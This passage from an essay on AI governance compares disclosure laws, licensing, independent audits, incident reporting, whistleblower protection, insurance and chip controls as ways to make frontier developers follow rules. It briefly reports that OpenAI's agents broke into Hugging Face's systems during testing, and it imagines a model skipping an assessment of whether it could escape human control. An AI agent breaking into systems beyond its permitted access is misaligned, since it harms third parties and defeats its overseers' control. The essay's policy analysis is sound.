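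*Law-Following AI* doesn't demand perfect compliance, partly because it accepts that legal systems need some disobedience in order to develop. It makes sense to be strictest about the laws that restrain the powerful and protect people from violence, and more relaxed about the rest. A government AI agent protects liberty by always refusing to help detain people without legal authority, whereas never overlooking a missing permit would mostly make life harder.

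AI could also change what laws look like. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett describe "microdirectives", rules that a computer works out for one person at one moment. In their example, which Günther discusses, a person who has been driving for twelve years gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour at 3:27 on a wet Tuesday afternoon. The legislature would set only a general aim, such as safe roads, and the computer would turn it into instructions.

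This could be fairer than a single limit for everyone. Günther doesn't object to all such technology, and he thinks it would be hard to argue against a device that stops drunk people from driving. He worries that each citizen would know only their own instructions, while the state knew everyone's. Power would also move from the legislature to the executive, which would run the system that turned aims into orders.

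This would make a government harder to restrain. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, a shared public standard lets citizens act together against a breach, and citizens would lose that standard under microdirectives. A driver fined for doing 55, for example, could not tell whether the mayor's friends had a limit of 60.

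## Which rules for AI developers work without their goodwill?

A developer that would rather ignore a law will follow it only if other people can penalize violations or prevent them. Whether they can depends on who would see a breach, who could act on it, what those people could withhold from the developer or impose on it, and what would happen if the developer refused to cooperate or the government refused to enforce the rule. These factors depend partly on how legislators word the rule.

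### Precise rules and broad standards

A legislature that wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities can write a precise rule, such as a named test for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because the legislature has to work out in advance what it wants. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to guess what a judge will consider reasonable, and then the judge has to decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

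Suppose that a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply, mostly in lawyers' fees. After n uses, the total costs in millions of dollars are

rule: 10 + 0.01n  standard: 1 + 0.5n

so the rule is cheaper from the nineteenth use. This favours rules for something like speeding, which happens millions of times a day. Frontier models are a harder case. A handful of companies release them, and a test that made sense in January may be useless by December. If the legislature had to rewrite the rule every year, it would need nineteen uses a year to justify the expense.

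These numbers don't account for evasion. A precise rule helps companies that want to obey it, but also those that want to stop just short of breaking it. A standard makes that harder, but it gives a company more room to argue, and often only the company knows what a precaution would have cost. Outsiders will also find it harder to agree that someone has broken a standard, and in Hadfield and Weingast's theory they need to agree before they can act together.

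### Chips designed to fit under the line

A company can respond to a precise rule by redesigning its product, as Nvidia did after the United States limited exports of AI chips to China in 2022. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the officials who set the limits assumed that AI capability depended on how good the chips were and how many a buyer could link together. Nvidia got the A800 under the limits by cutting its connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and slowed the H800 in the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that these chips were not far behind the originals, and that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems.

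The Commerce Department then switched to measuring total processing performance and performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. By November 2023 Nvidia had three more chips for China, and SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. One of them, the H20, had far less computing power than the chip it was based on but kept fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

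Chinese companies found gaps too. Huawei needed licences because it was on a list of restricted companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how it sold its Honor business to a government-backed consortium in 2020 and reportedly passed research teams and designs to Honor as well. The department never added Honor to the list, so Honor could deal with American suppliers again.

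Each redesign made the exported chips worse in some way, so the limits had some effect. In 2025 the department tried a stronger method, requiring Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 in China. But in August it approved the sales on terms that gave the American government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statute prohibits the department from charging fees for export licences. In January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, the department began case-by-case review of chips below a new pair of limits. Nvidia had spent three years redesigning chips to fit the government's limits, but its much more powerful H200 was already below both of the new ones.

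### Drafting against evasion

Careful definitions can close the most obvious gaps. A developer might train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it with fine-tuning, or divide its revenue between sister companies. Illinois's SB 315 addresses both by counting the computing power used in later fine-tuning along with the original training run, and by adding up the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

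A general anti-avoidance rule covers gaps that nobody anticipated. Britain adopted one for tax in 2013. It lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme even if the scheme satisfies every specific provision. An AI law could treat a release in the same way if the developer had arranged it mainly to escape testing. Companies reasonably complain that they can't plan if they learn a rule's scope only afterwards, and a hostile official could call almost anything avoidance. Britain's rule limits this danger by requiring the authority to consult an independent panel and to show that nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable. It would also help if the AI rule only restored the duty the company had avoided, without adding a penalty.

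A purpose clause is a milder version of the same idea. It states a law's aim and directs judges to interpret the law accordingly, which gives a court grounds to reject a reading that fits the law's wording but defeats its aim.

Britain has also required promoters of tax-avoidance schemes to report them since 2004, so that the government can close a loophole before many people use it. OpenAI published its narrow reading of its own framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A similar duty to send that reading to the attorney general a month earlier might have helped, because the two sides could have argued about it before the release.

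Regulators can also amend rules faster. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, without first publishing a regulation. In 2025 it did this to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Officials can therefore bargain a rule away as quickly as they can tighten it. A legislature could let an agency tighten rules by letter but require it to give public notice and reasons before loosening them.

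Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator permits it, so a company gains little from finding something the drafters forgot to prohibit. The company can still argue that what it does needs no licence.

### Permission before release

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Kelsey kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The company complained to her superiors, but it couldn't sell the drug in the meantime. By the time it withdrew the application in March 1962, European doctors had linked thalidomide to thousands of birth defects.

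A company that must wait for a licence loses money while the dispute continues, so it has a reason to produce the evidence. If the law only punishes breaches afterwards, the company keeps earning money during the dispute and has a reason to prolong it.

The thalidomide case also shows that a product can cause harm before its release. Richardson-Merrell had given American doctors more than two million tablets for what it called clinical trials, which needed no approval, and at least 17 American babies were born with the defects. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a licence required only for release would have come too late. The licence would also have to cover large training runs or extensive use inside the company.

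Regulators may come to depend on the companies they license. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and the agency missed the danger in the software behind the plane's two crashes. But it could still ground the plane, which mattered more to Boeing than any fine. The grounding lasted 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion.

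Waiting for approval could ruin a small company, which is a good reason to keep revenue and computing thresholds like those in the current laws. Threats to move abroad are less convincing. If a country requires a licence to sell a model there, a developer that trains the model elsewhere still needs the licence unless it gives up that country's customers.

From January 2027, Illinois's SB 315 forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Operating without one can cost the developer $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly lists names, addresses and owners, and the statute doesn't let the state reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

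### Who chooses the auditor?

The Illinois audits are more demanding. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' own documents. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must report material departures from the law's requirements. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

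These provisions still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

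SB 315 bans contingent fees, which addresses the crudest version of the Gujarat problem, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

The trade group CCIA also objects that no credible industry of independent AI auditors exists yet (reported in Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). The delay until 2028 gives one time to develop, and guaranteed customers will help. However, the first auditors may well have worked for the developers and hope to do so again, so the repeat measurements could matter even more than they did in Gujarat.

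Even a good auditor would have a limited job. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak safety framework could therefore pass every year.

### Incident reports and the people who know

An annual audit may uncover a problem months after it happened. State laws therefore also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

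A short deadline doesn't help if the law defines incidents too narrowly. Illinois copied California's rule that a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so Illinois probably wouldn't have received a report of the Hugging Face intrusion either. The Illinois law also lets members of the public report incidents, which is useful because a victim may notice one before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

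Reporting duties also tempt companies to hide what they would have to report. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and he received probation.

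Aviation regulators encourage pilots to report smaller errors. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and a pilot who does so within ten days generally avoids a penalty for an accidental violation. An AI law could likewise be lenient with developers that report promptly and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment.

Concealment is also riskier when employees can safely talk to the authorities. Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who reported a danger. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protection to safety staff. The newspaper could not find out who asked for the change. It compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, and found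 SB 53 weaker on every measure.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a more favourable account. California already protected every employee who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of law, and SB 53 turned several kinds of safety failure into violations. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company skipped an assessment promised in its framework. Employees covered by the new protection can also warn of a catastrophic danger before it hurts anyone, although the newspaper's comparison lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs.

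The amendments did less damage than the newspaper suggests, but they left gaps. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous capabilities, have neither kind of protection. An engineer outside the safety team is not protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Even covered employees have to judge whether a danger meets the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep them quiet. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

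Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that wider protection might have exposed trade secrets and led more people to use it unfairly. *More on SB 53* also warns of serious side-effects. But the law protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not leaks to newspapers or rivals, so extending it to contractors need not make any secret public.

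Money may matter more than legal protection to staff who own valuable shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing employees had stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company, a practice OpenAI had already abandoned. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds at large American health care companies, compared with 14% at large companies in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers. A share of SB 53's $1 million fine would be much less tempting than those rewards.

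### Making an executive sign

Prosecutors usually struggle to prove what an executive knew, a difficulty that American food law partly avoids. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to use it, but not that he had taken part in it.

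Few people would want to imprison someone on that basis. Requiring a signature is a fairer way to make an executive responsible, but it doesn't always work. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and a wilfully false certificate can bring 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under this law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

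Scrushy could say that his subordinates had deceived him about a complicated set of accounts. An AI law could require something simpler, such as a signed statement before each release that the company has carried out every assessment in its framework, with copies attached. An executive who signed when there were no assessments to attach would find it hard to claim that subordinates had deceived them.

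A government could misuse such a law to threaten executives it dislikes, which is a reason to keep the duty narrow and factual. Making it a state law would offer some protection against a president who wants to shield favored executives, since presidents can't pardon state crimes.

### Lawsuits and compulsory insurance

Under both SB 53 and SB 315, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Biometric privacy laws show how much this choice matters. Since 2008, Illinois has let people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general. Illinois users sued Facebook over its face-tagging feature in 2015 and settled for $650 million. The Texas attorney general later reached a larger settlement, $1.4 billion, with Facebook's parent company, Meta, but didn't sue anyone under the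 law until 2022, so companies in Texas had little to fear from it for more than a decade.

Private suits can expose companies to excessive damages. After the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan could count as a separate violation, the burger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature responded by limiting each person to one award but kept the right to sue.

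Victims of an AI disaster would struggle to prove in court that the developer had been careless, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, they would have to show only that the developer's activity caused their harm, as victims of blasting accidents do. Developers would object to paying for accidents that no precaution could have prevented. The usual answer is that they profit from the risk and can do more than anyone else to reduce it. But no liability rule deters a company from causing damage far beyond what it could pay for.

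Compulsory insurance helps with this, and it gives the insurer a reason to look closely at what it covers. Baker and Griffith found that the insurers of company directors rarely did so. In contrast, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the ones it insured. Those engineers could learn from many explosions, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

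Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Each American nuclear site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress capped their liability at that total, which critics call a subsidy. But every operator can lose money from a competitor's accident, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give Google a financial reason to object if OpenAI skipped a test. It could also help the largest companies keep out newcomers, so a government would have to set the terms of entry.

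### More than one enforcer

The second 737 Max crash happened on March 10, 2019. China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. Boeing's home regulator, in the United States, at first found no basis for grounding it but followed on March 13. It had certified the plane and was perhaps slow to doubt its own decision, but it could not stop other countries from acting and soon looked isolated.

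Frontier developers also answer to several enforcers, so if one state's attorney general decides not to sue, another still can. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because their laws are similar and developers operate in all three.

States can share a rule and still enforce it separately, which partly answers the complaint that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules. Illinois's SB 315 also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, if the state has found that standard at least roughly equivalent and it includes independent audits. But it bars the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which reduces the number of possible enforcers.

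Every extra enforcer is also another official who might attack a company for political reasons, but this is less dangerous when each has limited reach. A president with the only licensing power could shut a developer down everywhere to punish it, while a vindictive state attorney general can harass it in only one state.

### Chips, data centres and cloud services

Every frontier developer needs large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and data centers that use as much electricity as a town. Regulators can find chips and data centers much more easily than they can find software.

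The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. This could involve inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. In December 2026 the House added the bill to its annual defence legislation, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites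 a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel.

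A check like this shows roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing, so the threat to privacy is small. Buyers may still distrust it. China raised security concerns about the H20 after the United States approved its sale, and customers who fear hidden controls may turn to Chinese chips. Letting outside experts inspect the code would reassure some of them.

Location checks work against smugglers, but they don't restrain an American developer whose chips are where they should be. That would require chips that limit what the developer can do with them. Some researchers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a new authorisation every few months. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and whoever issued the authorisations could disable the chips of any company or country that used them. Requiring two independent bodies to approve each shutdown would reduce that danger,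 though a government that controlled both could still abuse the power.

Cloud providers could do a lot to enforce rules on AI developers without new hardware, because they know who their customers are and how much computing they use, and they can cut a customer off. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has in OpenAI, so these providers would probably act against a developer only if the law made them liable for serving it. Congress used that approach against TikTok, and Apple and Google complied until letters from the attorney general removed their fear of liability.

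### One release under two laws

Suppose a developer has promised in its published framework to assess whether each new model could escape human control, but it is behind schedule and wants to release its latest model without the assessment. OpenAI's missing risk tiers led to a dispute about a promise of this kind.

The first law, like SB 53, requires disclosure and caps the fine. The developer releases the model and starts earning money. Some weeks later, a watchdog notices that the safety report omits the assessment and complains to the attorney general. The developer replies that it did equivalent work under another document. The attorney general may demand the files, argue about how much the developer must hand over, and sue. If the state wins, perhaps two years later, the court can fine the developer up to $1 million for the violation, but the developer may have replaced the model twice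 by then.

Under the second law, nobody may offer the model to the public without a licence, and the regulator can't issue one until it has an independent assessor's report. Cloud providers are liable if they run an unlicensed model for the public, and a developer's compulsory insurance doesn't cover unlicensed models. The developer has no licence because its application lacks the report. It could launch anyway, but its cloud provider would have to break the law too, and its business customers would be relying on an uninsured supplier. Completing the assessment is probably the quickest way to get the model on sale.

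| | Disclosure law with a capped fine | Licence on which cloud providers and insurers depend |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the breach? | Staff, and outsiders who read the safety report closely | The regulator, because a document is missing |
| Who can act? | The attorney general | The regulator, cloud providers and insurers |
| What can they do? | Win a fine after a lawsuit | Withhold permission, computing power and insurance |
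| What if the developer refuses? | It sells the model while the case continues | It needs its own data centres and has no insurance |
| What if the government does nothing? | The model stays on sale | The model stays off sale |

The second law is much stronger against an unwilling developer, but it has gaps. Google and xAI own large data centres, so they depend less on anyone else's. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs no cloud provider afterwards, because anyone can download and run the model. For these companies, the law would have to rely more on insurers, paying customers and the executives who sign the release.

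Requiring approval is also far more dangerous in the wrong hands. A president who wanted to punish Anthropic could leave its application undecided. Legislators could make approval automatic after a deadline, but Kelsey had to work around such a rule, and a negligent regulator would then let everything through. A better rule would let the applicant ask a court to order a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date. An independent board whose members serve staggered terms would also help, as long as the president couldn't dismiss them at will.

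A friendly government could grant the licence without a proper assessment. The law can limit the consequences by stating that a licence is no defence if the model hurts someone. Regulatory approval often doesn't protect American drug makers from liability either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep the damages she had won from a drug's manufacturer, although federal regulators had approved the warning label. An insurer that would have to pay such damages has a reason to check the assessment, even when the regulator doesn't.

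### If the executive or the courts fail

The disclosure law stops working as soon as its one enforcer loses interest. Incident reports fail almost as quickly, because nobody reads or acts on them. Audits stay useful somewhat longer, because customers, journalists and shareholders can still use the published summaries. Licensing can fail if the licensing authority approves every developer who is in favour or refuses every developer who isn't.

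Private lawsuits can proceed even when the executive doesn't enforce the law, provided that the statute lets people sue and the courts still work. Other states can also keep enforcing their own laws unless Congress overrides them. The second law would therefore be more durable if states and injured people could also sue a cloud provider that served an unlicensed model. A president's promise not to enforce the law would then reassure the provider much less than the attorney general's letters reassured Apple.

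If the courts fail while the executive still works, private suits, damages and criminal trials lose most of their force. So does compulsory insurance, because insurers won't worry about judgments that nobody can obtain. Licensing and chip controls keep working, since officials can withhold licences and chips without asking a judge, but nobody could then stop those officials from using these powers against critics. Hardware that can be shut down on command is the design most likely to survive a collapse of the courts, and it would also be the most dangerous to leave in the hands of officials nobody can check.

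If both fail, only people outside the government's control can still restrain a developer. Employees and customers can leave. Foreign regulators can close their markets, which matters to a company with millions of users in Europe. AI agents that refuse unlawful work might also help, if independent testers had checked them beforehand. Foreign suppliers can withhold equipment, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a data centre keeps running for years on the chips it already has, so a developer cut off from new ones could go on selling its current models.
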